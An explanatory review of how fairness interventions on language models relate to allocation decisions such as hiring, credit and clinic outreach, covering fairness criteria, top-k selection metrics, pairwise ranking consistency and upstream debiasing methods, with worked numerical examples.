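# Fairness interventions in language models and their effects on allocation decisions

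## From a language model's output to a decision about who gets what

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. After further training it can follow instructions and answer questions. Organisations now use language models to score job applications, assess requests for credit, sort patients by need and draft messages to those patients. This work often leads to an allocation decision, which gives or denies someone a limited good such as an interview, a loan or a clinic slot.

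Language models can pick up old prejudices from the text they learn from. A fairness intervention, also called debiasing, is any change to a model, its inputs, its instructions or its outputs that aims to reduce unfair differences between groups. Developers usually make and test these changes on the model itself. Any effect on a person applying for a loan, for example, comes several steps later.

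### Harm by portrayal and harm by denial

In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues distinguished two kinds of harm caused by automated systems. Allocational harm, as Suresh and Guttag restate it in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), occurs when a system withholds opportunities or resources from certain people or groups. Representational harm concerns how a system portrays a group, for example through stereotypes. Crawford presented the distinction the same year in a keynote at a large machine-learning conference, which Gizmodo covered in *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*. She illustrated allocational harm with a hypothetical bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women, and representational harm with photo software that had labelled Black people as gorillas.

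Stereotyped output can lead to unfair decisions about who gets what. Crawford cited a 2013 report by Latanya Sweeney, who noticed that a web search for a "black-sounding" name brought up adverts for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant and sees those adverts may turn the applicant down. But this link is only a possibility. A model could write stereotyped stories and still rank job applicants evenly, or describe every group respectfully and still rank applicants from one group last.

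Researchers have been slow to check which of these happens. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that their motives were often vague and poorly matched to their measurements. Thirty of the papers cited allocational harm as a motive, but only four of those proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) point out in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* that even those four studied gender bias in classifying people by occupation, which is quite different from deciding whom to hire.

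*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) is a later and much wider count. It covers 791 measures of ethical qualities, collected from 257 computing articles in a search that ended in February 2024. A quarter of the measures concern allocational harm. But 87.5% of the 367 fairness measures assess the model or its output, and the reviewers found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced.

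Two more terms describe where researchers measure bias. Intrinsic bias means skewed associations in the model itself, apart from any task. For instance, a word embedding association test compares the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words, and might find women's names closer to "family" than to "career". Extrinsic bias means differences between groups in the model's performance or decisions on a task. A test of extrinsic bias is more closely related to allocation, but does not necessarily measure it. If a model labels one group's medical notes less accurately than another's, that is extrinsic bias even if nobody acts on the labels.

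### Twenty slots and two hundred notes

Suppose a clinic has notes on 200 patients who may have missed care, but staff time for only 20 outreach calls. It wants to call the patients who would benefit, and it uses a language model to read the notes.

Before a clinic uses a language model, a developer pretrains it on text, mostly from the web. Skewed portrayals in that text can lead the model to encode assumptions about who is creditworthy, employable or deserving of services, according to Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. In alignment training, the developer then uses example answers and human judgements of answers to teach the model to follow instructions and human norms. Ziems and colleagues write that alignment data privileges the annotators' ideas of professionalism, risk and appropriate behaviour. Those ideas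 might affect how a model interprets a note that calls a patient "difficult".

The clinic then adapts the model to its purpose. It may write a prompt, a plain-language instruction placed before each note, or fine-tune the model by training it further on past notes with known results. *Fair Like Us?* (2026), an audit of how models and people judge the same allocations, warns that if a model's fairness behaviour depends on how the prompt is phrased, the model can shape outcomes in ways its operators do not intend.

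For each note, the model returns a score or a yes/no answer. A yes/no answer usually has a score behind it, the probability the model assigns to "yes", which software can use if it has access to it. The clinic's software sorts the 200 patients by score and selects the top 20, a fixed quota written as k = 20. A patient who moves from rank 21 to rank 20 therefore gains a call, while one who moves from 150 to 90 does not. Cyberey and colleagues studied this gap between predictions and decisions, which is why metrics that compare groups' average scores can miss disparities in who gets selected. If the clinic uses only the yes/no answers, the model might answer yes for 60 patients, and the clinic would need another rule to choose 20 of them.

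A nurse or doctor then signs off the list. They may catch the model's mistakes, but its output may also lead them into new ones. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, gave clinicians cases from the United States medical licensing examination together with model-written information. On average, the clinicians switched from a correct to an incorrect answer 2.81% of the time. The reasons they gave linked the switches to language that invites known biases, such as deference to authority or anchoring on a first claim. The rate is low, and the experiment did not compare groups of patients, but the result means that a clinician's sign-off is not a fully independent check.

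The last stage is the outcome, which is whether the patient answers the phone call and then receives care. Evidence is much scarcer at this stage. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) reviewed 467 papers in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* and found that all of them used retrospective data, meaning records of past events.

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) sorts fairness interventions into four families by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes what goes into the model, in-training changes how it learns, intra-processing changes its behaviour during use without further training, and post-processing changes its output.

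| Link in the chain | What an intervention changes there | Usual family |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The balance of groups in the training text, or the objective the model learns to meet | Pre-processing or in-training |
| Alignment training | The example answers and preferences that teach the model its norms | Pre-processing or in-training |
| Fine-tuning | The clinic's own training records, or a penalty for unequal treatment | Pre-processing or in-training |
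| Prompt and patient note | The instruction ("do not consider race"), or the names and pronouns in the note | Pre-processing |
| Internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads | The signal that carries race or gender | Intra-processing |
| Score, ranking and quota | The cut-off for each group, or the order of the list | Post-processing |
| Human sign-off | What the reviewer sees and must justify | Outside the four families |

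The boundaries between these types of intervention are loose. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package that collects such methods for programmers, treats changes at the time of use as very similar to traditional post-processing. It matters more to the clinic that later stages can undo an earlier intervention. For example, a developer can remove an association in pretraining, and the clinic can reintroduce it by training the model on its own records.

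### How the model enters the decision

The clinic's prompt is one design among several, and the same bias can take a different route in each.

The most indirect design uses the language model as a feature extractor. The model turns each note into a list of numbers, and a separate, simpler program combines them with age or test results to make the prediction. The effect of the language model's skewed associations on the ranking depends on how much weight the second program learns to give them.

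A fine-tuned classifier outputs its prediction directly. Gallegos and colleagues describe the pattern as "pre-train, then fine-tune", in which a general model learns a specific task from a fairly small set of labelled examples. At the clinic, the labels would come from earlier decisions or results, so the classifier can learn any unfairness in them, in addition to any it learned in pretraining.

A prompted judge may have no labelled examples. The user describes the task in words and the model rates the person. In a hiring experiment of this kind, Cyberey and colleagues gave ten models the résumés of candidates for four real job listings and asked whether each candidate fitted the job. They then ranked the candidates by the models' scores and filled a quota from the top. Each pool had one candidate from each of eight groups, formed by combining two genders with four racial or ethnic groups.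 The name on each résumé signalled the candidate's group.

The model may also summarise the note for the nurse who decides, or write the message to the patient. It may draft the decision rule, such as two points for a missed appointment and three for living alone, which the clinic then runs as ordinary software without the model. An auditor who tests how the model scores patients would learn little about these uses.

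### Five criteria for a fair selection

We need some notation to say whether the clinic's list is fair. Let A be a person's group, a or b, and let S be their score. Let Y = 1 if the person is qualified, which here means that a call from the clinic would help them, and let Ŷ = 1 if the clinic selects them. P(… | …) is the probability that the first condition holds among people for whom the second holds.

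- Demographic parity asks for equal selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). The difference between the two sides is the demographic parity gap.
- Equal opportunity asks for equal selection rates among qualified people: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b). The difference is the equal opportunity gap.
- Equalized odds adds the same demand for unqualified people: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b) for y = 1 and y = 0. Groups then have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.
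- Calibration asks that a score mean the same thing in every group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b) for every score s.
- Counterfactual invariance asks that a decision stay the same when only the person's group changes: f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), where f is the model and X(z) is the note as it would have read had the person belonged to group z.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity because they found two flaws in demographic parity. It lets a decision-maker choose qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the same percentage of each group is chosen. It can also rule out a perfect decision.

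A numerical example illustrates the second objection. Suppose the clinic's 200 patients form two groups of 100, with 50 qualified people in group a and 25 in group b, and the clinic has 75 slots and a flawless selector. Every qualified person gets a call and no unqualified person does, so equal opportunity and equalized odds both hold. But the selection rates are 50% and 25%, so demographic parity fails by 25 points. To equalize the rates with the same 75 slots, the clinic would have to take about 37 people from group a and 38 from group b. Thirteen qualified people in group a would lose their calls to 13 people in group b whom a call would not help, and the equal opportunity gap would rise from zero to 26 points.

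The conflict remains when the clinic can call only some of the qualified patients, though the numbers change. With the real quota of 20, a selector that makes no errors and treats all qualified patients alike would pick about 13 from group a and 7 from group b. Parity would require 10 from each. All 20 could still be qualified, so the clinic would waste no calls, but a qualified patient would have a 20% chance of being picked in group a and a 40% chance in group b.

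Real selectors make mistakes, and then further criteria collide. Take one that finds 80% of the qualified people in each group and is right about 80% of those it selects in each group. In group a it selects 50 people, 40 of them qualified. In group b it selects 25, of whom 20 are qualified. It looks even-handed, but it wrongly selects 10 of the 50 unqualified people in group a, or 20%, and 5 of the 75 in group b, under 7%. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that forces this:

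FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that is qualified. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected people who are qualified. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they must differ in FPR, FNR, or both.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. The score's maker replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups reoffended at different rates in the data, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

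Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about three conditions on scores. The first is strict calibration, which means, for example, that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group are qualified. The second and third are that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and that unqualified people do too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is close to true. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including a committee of humans, so no intervention on a model can avoid it.

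Drawing 20 names at random is a useful check on the value of the criteria. On average, the draw satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, and it would also satisfy counterfactual invariance. It fails calibration because everyone has the same score, while half of one group and a quarter of the other are qualified. It also sends most of the calls to people who do not need them.

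Lung cancer screening is a real example of unequal base rates. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues applied a lung cancer risk score to patients from a national screening trial, using a cut-off of 2% risk for everyone. The score placed 74% of Black, 62% of white, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian patients above the cut-off. Among patients who had lung cancer, it missed 10% of Black, 13% of white, 44% of Hispanic and 28% of Asian patients. The single cut-off therefore produced unequal selection rates and unequal error rates. Coots and colleagues attribute the differences in selection mainly to how risk is distributed in each group.

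Equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration also depend on Y, which is often a proxy for the outcome of interest. For example, a health system that wants to find patients in need may train its model to predict spending, because spending is in its records. Groups with poorer access to care spend less at the same level of need, so the model can satisfy equal opportunity for "high spenders" and still allocate too little to those groups. Coots and colleagues call this problem label bias.

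Counterfactual invariance does not require Y, which is part of its appeal, and it protects individuals, whereas the other criteria compare totals. However, nobody can observe the note that a doctor would have written about the same patient in another group. Testers instead change the name and pronouns in the existing note, run both versions, and measure the flip rate, which is the share of pairs that get different decisions. If the doctor writes shorter notes about some groups of patients, the edited note is just as short, so the test does not detect the difference.

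*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) proved that the relationship between invariance and the group criteria depends on how the data were generated. An invariant model satisfies equalized odds when the outcome affects the text, as an illness affects what a doctor writes down. It satisfies demographic parity when the text affects the outcome, as an essay affects its grade, provided that people's inclusion in the data did not depend on group and outcome. But satisfying either criterion does not make a model invariant, since a model can have equal rates across groups and still change its answer about a particular patient when the name changes.

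## Measuring disparity in who is selected

The clinic's software calls the 20 patients with the highest scores. An intervention that raises one group's scores changes who gets a call only if it moves someone in that group into the top 20.

Computer scientists call this procedure top-k selection. Each of the n people in the pool has a rank r, from 1 for the highest score to n for the lowest, and the software selects everyone with r ≤ k. For two groups, A and B, the parity and opportunity gaps then depend on the quota:

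- ΔDP(k) = (share of A with r ≤ k) − (share of B with r ≤ k)
- ΔEO(k) = (share of qualified people in A with r ≤ k) − (share of qualified people in B with r ≤ k)

An auditor has to fix a pool and a quota before calculating either gap. Comparing the groups' scores directly is easier, and many audits do only that, but it can give the opposite answer. *The Mismeasure of Man and Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024), the first version of the hiring experiment by Cyberey and colleagues, gives an example. (Hannah Cyberey published it as Hannah Chen.) Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, gave Black and Hispanic men higher average scores than white men. But when the researchers selected two candidates from each pool of eight, white men's selection rate was 7 points higher than Black men's and 3 points higher than Hispanic men's.

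### Four ways to compare two groups' scores

The average score gap is the simplest measure:

δ = (mean score in A) − (mean score in B)

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the whole distributions. Let P(x) and Q(x) be the shares of A and B that have score x, and let M(x) be the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x)/M(x)]

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the groups have no score in common.

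Earth mover's distance treats each distribution as a heap of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one into the other:

EMD = ∫ |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| dt

Here F(t) is the share of a group with a score of t or less. If the groups are the same size, we can calculate the distance by sorting each group's scores, pairing them in order across the groups, and averaging the differences.

Rank-biserial correlation ignores the size of the scores. It pairs every member of A with every member of B and counts a pair as favourable if the member of A has the higher score:

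R = (favourable pairs − unfavourable pairs) / (all pairs)

R runs from −1, when everyone in B outscores everyone in A, to 1, when the reverse is true. Chen and colleagues proposed R as a measure of allocational bias and named it the Rank-Allocational-Based Bias Index (RABBI).

Suppose three people in group A have scores of 8, 8 and 2, and three people in group B all have scores of 6. Both groups average 6, so the average gap is zero. Of the nine pairs, six favour A (each 8 against each 6) and three favour B, so the rank-biserial correlation is R = (6 − 3)/9 = 0.33. With a quota of 2, both places go to A, and the parity gap is 67 percentage points in A's favour, the same direction as R.

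Both distribution measures are above zero in this example, but they can never be negative, so they do not show which group gains. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 1 because the groups share no score. It would still be 1 if everyone in B had a 9 instead of a 6, although both places would then go to B. The earth mover's distance is 2.67, and it would be the same if A's scores were 10, 4 and 4, although each group would then get one place.

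### Résumés, essays and simulated selections

Cyberey and colleagues tested how well each measure predicts gaps in who gets selected, using ten models and two tasks. The first task was the résumé screening described earlier, with one candidate from each of eight groups in every pool. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, wrote six résumé templates for each job, representing candidates with a high, medium or low chance of being hired, and the researchers counted the high-chance templates as qualified. They used 100 names per group and simulated 1,800 selection rounds, with quotas of one to five places.

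The second task was grading real essays by native English speakers and by English learners from ten Asian countries and territories, eleven groups in total. The writers argued about either part-time jobs for students or a smoking ban in restaurants. Each of the simulation's 1,200 rounds used ten randomly drawn essays. An essay counted as qualified if its human rating was at or above the median. The reference group was white men for résumés and native speakers for essays.

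For each combination of model, job or topic, and group, the researchers calculated a score-based measure and the gap in the simulated selections. The table gives the correlation between the two, where 1 means the measure tracks the gap perfectly and 0 means it does not track the gap at all. The two distribution measures have no sign, so the researchers compared them with the absolute size of the gap.

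| Measure taken on scores | Résumés, parity gap | Résumés, opportunity gap | Essays, parity gap | Essays, opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

In résumé screening, the average gap's correlations with both selection gaps were too weak to distinguish from chance. In essay grading, it tracked the parity gap almost as well as the rank-biserial correlation did, but it tracked the opportunity gap clearly less well. An auditor who had checked the average gap only on essays would have trusted it.

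The distribution of the scores explains much of the difference. A résumé's score was the probability that the model answered "Yes". These scores were skewed and heavy-tailed, with most towards one side and some extreme values far from the rest. If a model gives most candidates about 0.9 and a few about 0.1, the low scores reduce their group's average but don't affect which candidate ranks first. An essay's score was the average of the marks from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability that the model gave to each. These scores were less skewed and had fewer extreme values, so a group with a higher average usually also had more essays near the top.

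A further result supports this explanation. The models also compared candidates two at a time, and the "average gap" was then the share of pairs in which the model consistently preferred the member of group A. This share depends on how candidates rank, not on the size of any score. Its correlation with the parity gap for résumés was 0.85, up from 0.13 for the original average gap and about the same as rank-biserial's.

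The average gap's correlation with the parity gap for résumés stayed weak, between 0.13 and 0.19, as the quota rose from one place to five. Most of the other measures improved until about three places and then levelled off.

The choice of measure also affects which model a company would buy. Cyberey and colleagues ranked the ten models by fairness under each measure and compared these rankings with the ranking by actual selection gaps. For résumés, the average gap and the distribution measures were unreliable, so a company that used them could choose a less fair model over a fairer one. The rank-biserial correlation gave a ranking closer to the one based on actual selection gaps.

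The models are now old. They include versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, and nine of the ten have 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) or fewer, so the size of their bias is little guide to the bias of a model that an employer might use in late 2026. The arithmetic of quotas still holds, but the correlations depend on how a model's scores are distributed, and the average gap could work better or worse for a newer model. Some newer evidence suggests that the choice of measure still matters. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés with subtle social cues. The average disparity between groups was almost the same when the models compared candidates directly (0.065) as when they scored and shortlisted them (0.063). But a second measure, the deviation from the ideal result for each method, was 0.201 for direct comparison and 0.702 for shortlisting.

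The simulated pools are a more serious limitation. Every résumé pool had exactly one candidate from each group, which is rare in real applicant pools, and another language model generated the qualifications for strong and weak candidates. The quotas were also generous. Choosing one of eight candidates is a selection rate of 12.5%, while an employer with hundreds of applicants might interview 2% of them. The experiment did not test how well rank-biserial correlation works at such low selection rates, and there are reasons to expect it to do worse.

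### Gaps at the top of the list

Suppose group A has scores of 9, 5 and 1, and group B has 6, 5 and 4. Both means are 5, so the difference in means is zero. The rank-biserial correlation is also zero, because of the nine ways to pair an A score with a B score, four favour A, four favour B and one is a tie. Yet with a quota of 1, the candidate selected is the one from group A who scored 9.

| Quota | Scores selected | Places for A | Places for B | Parity gap |
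|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | +33 points |
| 2 | 9, 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 9, 6, 5, 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 9, 6, 5, 5, 4 | 2 | 3 | −33 points |

With three places, the result depends on how the software breaks the tie between the two scores of five. The rank-biserial correlation adds up wins over the whole list, so A's advantage at the top cancels its disadvantage at the bottom. No single number could describe the disparity correctly for every quota, because the same six scores favour A when there are few places and B when there are many.

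The same weakness affects a family of fairness measures. The chance that a random member of A outscores a random member of B, with ties counted as half, is an area under the curve (AUC), and R = 2 × AUC − 1. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) examines rules that require AUCs to be equal across groups, using the example of a bank that scores borrowers. Among people who would repay, one group's scores are spread fairly evenly between 0.6 and 1, while the other group's are mostly above 0.8, with a few low ones. People who would default have the same scores in both groups. The AUCs match because people who would repay outrank defaulters equally often in each group. But a bank with a high cut-off approves many more of the people who would repay from the second group. Vogel and colleagues therefore proposed training the scoring system to equalise error rates at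 the cut-offs the bank expects to use.

New York City's rules for auditing hiring software had the same problem. A first draft told auditors to compare groups' mean scores, and a revised version told them to compare the share of each group above the median. The second measure is equivalent to simulating the selection of the top half of the pool, but most employers select a much smaller share. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) showed in *Local Law 144* that both measures can miss large gaps. They worked for Holistic AI, a company with an interest in how auditors measure bias, but anyone can check their main example, in which two groups have bell-shaped score distributions with the same mean of 50 but different spreads.

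To apply that example to the clinic, suppose each group has 100 patients and scores are more spread out in group B (a standard deviation of 14 points) than in group A (6 points). The groups have the same mean and median, and the rank-biserial correlation is zero. But the clinic calls the 20 patients with the highest scores, all above about 63, and on average two of them are in group A and 18 in group B. If the clinic could call 180 patients instead, group A would get more of the calls, because most of the 20 patients left out would be in group B.

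Filippi and colleagues also looked at real recruitment data on 77,460 candidates. The recruitment company used ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and accepted those above 50. The researchers applied the four-fifths rule, a convention in American employment law under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. They checked each model for gender and for ethnicity, for a total of 20 cases. In four of them, the median test and the company's actual cut-off gave different results, and in three of those four, only the actual cut-off revealed a violation. The comparison of means understated the disparity in all four. The two tests agreed in the other 16 cases, so the median was often an adequate substitute, but an auditor using only the median would not have known in which cases it was adequate.

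One group's scores can be more spread out than another's even if the scorer has no prejudice. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models two groups with the same distribution of true quality, where the scorer makes larger random errors about one group. If fewer than half the candidates can win a place, the group that the scorer judges more precisely gets too few places, because large errors push some members of the other group to the top. In this model, equal selection rates also raise the average quality of those selected. That result depends on the groups being equally good and on the scorer's errors spreading the scores out. A model that gives a middling score whenever a patient's note has little detail would instead squeeze together the scores of the group with less detailed notes, and that group would get fewer calls.

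Rank-biserial therefore approximates the results of simulating the real quota better than the average gap does, but it doesn't replace the simulation. To run the simulation, an auditor draws pools that resemble the organisation's own applicants, ranks each pool, selects the top k, and repeats this many times to find the average gaps and their uncertainty. If the quota varies from month to month, the auditor can plot the gap for every plausible k. The simulation requires little beyond the scores an audit has already collected, although the opportunity gap also requires some record of who was qualified.

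Some recent audits of language models have begun to measure who is selected. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) asked models to estimate salaries for twelve versions of each résumé that differed only in race and gender. It reports the gaps in dollars, along with a win rate (how often a version gets a higher salary than the others) and a shortlist rate (how often it gets the highest of all). The shortlist rate is in effect the selection rate when only one version can be chosen. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) proposes nine measures for rankings, each with a confidence interval and a threshold based on the four-fifths rule. Its test pools include both qualified and unqualified candidates, so an auditor can see who is wrongly ranked lower or higher.

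### Building a ranking from pairwise choices

A simulation can be no more accurate than the ranking it starts from. Many systems build the ranking by showing the model two people at a time, asking which should come first, and combining the answers, rather than asking for a score. Cyberey and colleagues, for instance, showed each pair in both orders. A candidate earned one point for winning both times and half a point if the model changed its answer, and candidates were ranked by their total points.

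Tests that compare two candidates need to present them in both orders because models often favour a person for being listed first or second. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found that this effect was typically stronger than gender bias in the models tested. Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, also found that the order of candidates in the prompt could sway a model's choice.

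Researchers disagree about how much order effects matter. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that they are mostly a way of expressing indifference. For example, a model choosing between two equally good options might always take the first, and averaging its answers across both orders would correctly produce a tie. In support, the study found that averaged answers better predicted a model's other choices and that order effects were rarer in larger models. But Yin and colleagues found cases in which the order led a model to pick a strictly worse option, which indifference cannot explain. Averaging would produce a tie in such cases, even though one candidate should have won.

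Showing both orders doubles the computation, so some systems use a single order. If that order is random, the bias adds noise but does not consistently favour one group. If it is alphabetical or follows the date of application, it could favour whichever group tends to come first. Giving the model the whole list at once does not avoid the problem. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models chose from lists of up to 160 options, and as the lists grew they increasingly chose options near the start, although the right answers were evenly spread. The options were not people, but choosing from a long list of applicants would be a similar task.

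When two candidates are equally qualified, there is no right choice between them. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) suggests letting the model abstain, then counting two kinds of error: choosing the less qualified candidate, and abstaining when one is clearly better. Filling a quota eventually requires a choice, even between equally qualified candidates. The study's test of fairness for these pairs is that each group should be chosen about half the time.

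Pairwise answers can also contradict one another. Suppose a model puts Ana ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of Carla, and Carla ahead of Ana. Statisticians call this a circular triple, and no ranking fits all three answers. Each candidate has one win, so if there is only one place, the tie-break determines who gets it.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) counted circular triples in the judgments of three small open models. The models compared pairs of households or patients, in random order, and judged which was more vulnerable or more urgent. The household records came from St. Louis, where homeless services assess how vulnerable people are to decide who gets scarce housing. They covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. The patient records covered 500 emergency department visits at a Boston hospital. Because there were so many pairs, the models judged a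 random 40% of them.

Rank Centrality then turned the choices into a ranked list of households. The method models a random walk between households that tends to move from the loser of a comparison to the winner. Each household's score is the share of time the walk spends there.

The researchers measured two kinds of consistency. The first, within a single run, is the coefficient of consistency:

ζ = 1 − (number of circular triples) / (largest possible number)

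A ζ of 1 means no contradictions. In a long list, ζ is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share of triples that are circular. A judge who tossed a coin for each pair would make about a quarter of the triples circular and score close to zero. The second kind is agreement between two runs. Kendall's τ measures this as the share of pairs that both runs put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

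The values of ζ ranged from 0.79 for Qwen on families to 0.93 for Llama on single adults, so about 2% to 5% of triples were circular. Agreement between runs was at least 0.85, so two runs disagreed on at most about 7% of pairs. No model was best on both measures. Llama had the lowest share of circular triples on all four datasets. Qwen gave the most repeatable rankings on all four, but had the highest share of circular triples on three of them.

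The two problems also need different remedies. Judging more pairs made the rankings more repeatable but left the share of circular triples about the same. The researchers therefore recommend running a small trial before any full ranking, in which the model judges all 435 pairs among 30 people, and calculating ζ from the results. More comparisons will not help if ζ is low, but they will if ζ is high and the rankings still vary between runs.

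The share of circular triples also stayed roughly constant as the lists grew longer. The share should fall towards zero under the standard statistical model of pairwise choice, because most pairs in a long list are far apart and easy to judge, and contradictions arise only among people with similar needs. The constant share suggests that the models also made mistakes about people with very different needs, and those mistakes are more likely to move someone across the cut-off.

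Neither measure shows how often that happens, since both average over the whole list, as rank-biserial does. Disagreement on 7% of pairs is harmless if those pairs are all near the bottom. For an allocation, it is more direct to run the ranking twice and count how many of the top k names are the same. Those names may be sensitive to small changes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers, and found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first. The study looked for the most damaging votes to remove, so this is a worst case.

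Consistency also depends heavily on the set-up. A year earlier, in *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had ranked the same St. Louis households with two small models, one of them the same version of Llama. Two runs of the same model correlated at only 0.03 to 0.48. For the later study, the team rewrote the prompts to improve consistency, defined vulnerability explicitly and asked for a short reason with each choice. All the models in both ranking experiments had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, because the team would not send confidential records to an outside company. Larger models might be more consistent.

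A consistent ranking can still be wrong. In the 2025 study, the models' rankings had almost no correlation with the official vulnerability scores. They were also no better than those scores at predicting who had received intensive housing help, and the scores were themselves poor predictors except for single adults. The 2026 study did not repeat these comparisons or measure disparities between groups. As its authors acknowledge, their measures cannot detect a model whose bias is perfectly consistent. For example, a model that ranked every household from one group below every household from another could score a perfect 1 on both measures.

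## Debiasing a pretrained model before it is put to a task

If the clinic finds that one group gets too few calls, it could correct the ranking or look for a language model whose developer has already removed the stereotypes behind the problem. The second option is attractive because many organisations build on the same few pretrained models, so one fix might serve them all.

Debiasing a pretrained model works only if the model's stereotypes cause the unfair decisions. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) called this the bias transfer hypothesis, which holds that social biases a model picks up in pretraining become harmful behaviour on particular tasks after fine-tuning. If the hypothesis is false, debiasing could give a model excellent scores on stereotype tests without changing the clinic's list.

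Small organisations have the most to gain from debiasing a model before it is put to a task. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that anyone who corrects bias at the task stage has to choose a suitable fairness measure, collect people's demographic data, and start again for each new task.

### How developers weaken an association

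In counterfactual data augmentation, the developer adds a copy of every training sentence like "she is a nurse" with the group changed ("he is a nurse"), so the model trains on both equally often. The method also works on task data. A bank could copy each loan record, switch the applicant's sex and keep the result the same. Other details may have to change too, since a word like "husband" would still reveal the applicant's original sex.

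Projection changes the list of numbers, h, with which a model represents a word or sentence. The developer looks for the directions v₁ to vₖ along which male and female versions of the same text differ most, then subtracts the part of h that lies along them:

ĥ = h − γ Σ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ vⱼ

Here ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ measures how far h extends in direction vⱼ, and γ sets the strength of the correction. If h is (3, 2), the only gender direction is (1, 0), and γ is 1, the result is (0, 2), which removes the gender component and leaves the rest unchanged.

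Unlearning is further training in which some updates adjust the model's weights to make chosen text less likely, whereas ordinary training makes its example text more likely. Engineers developed it to remove private or copyrighted material. The aim is different for stereotypes, because a fair model should still be able to produce the words "women" and "men", but with equal probability.

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that makes stereotyped sentences less likely and their opposites more likely, and penalises changes on unrelated text. Lowering one set of sentences and raising the other can leave the model with the opposite bias, and when that happens, the method swaps the two sets and continues. On a test where 50% means no preference, Llama 3 8B's preference for stereotyped sentences fell from 67.7% to 51.7%, with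 almost no loss of language ability. But these results are from stereotype tests, which don't measure whether the method changes who gets a loan or a phone call.

### Early evidence from fine-tuned models

Jin and colleagues found that the effect of debiasing could last through fine-tuning. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to detect hate speech while penalising it for relying on group names such as "Muslim". They then discarded the part that makes the final prediction and fine-tuned the rest on a different hate speech dataset, with no further debiasing. They measured bias by adding up how far the false positive rate for sentences mentioning each group was from the overall rate.

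In one of these experiments, the total fell from 20.0 for a model with no first stage to 12.2 for the debiased one. Most of the improvement came from the extra training, since a model that went through the first stage without the penalty scored 14.0. Applying the penalty during the final fine-tuning worked much better than either, with a total of 4.2. Early debiasing also failed in some cases. When the second task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, the model debiased in the first stage was slightly more biased than one that had skipped that stage.

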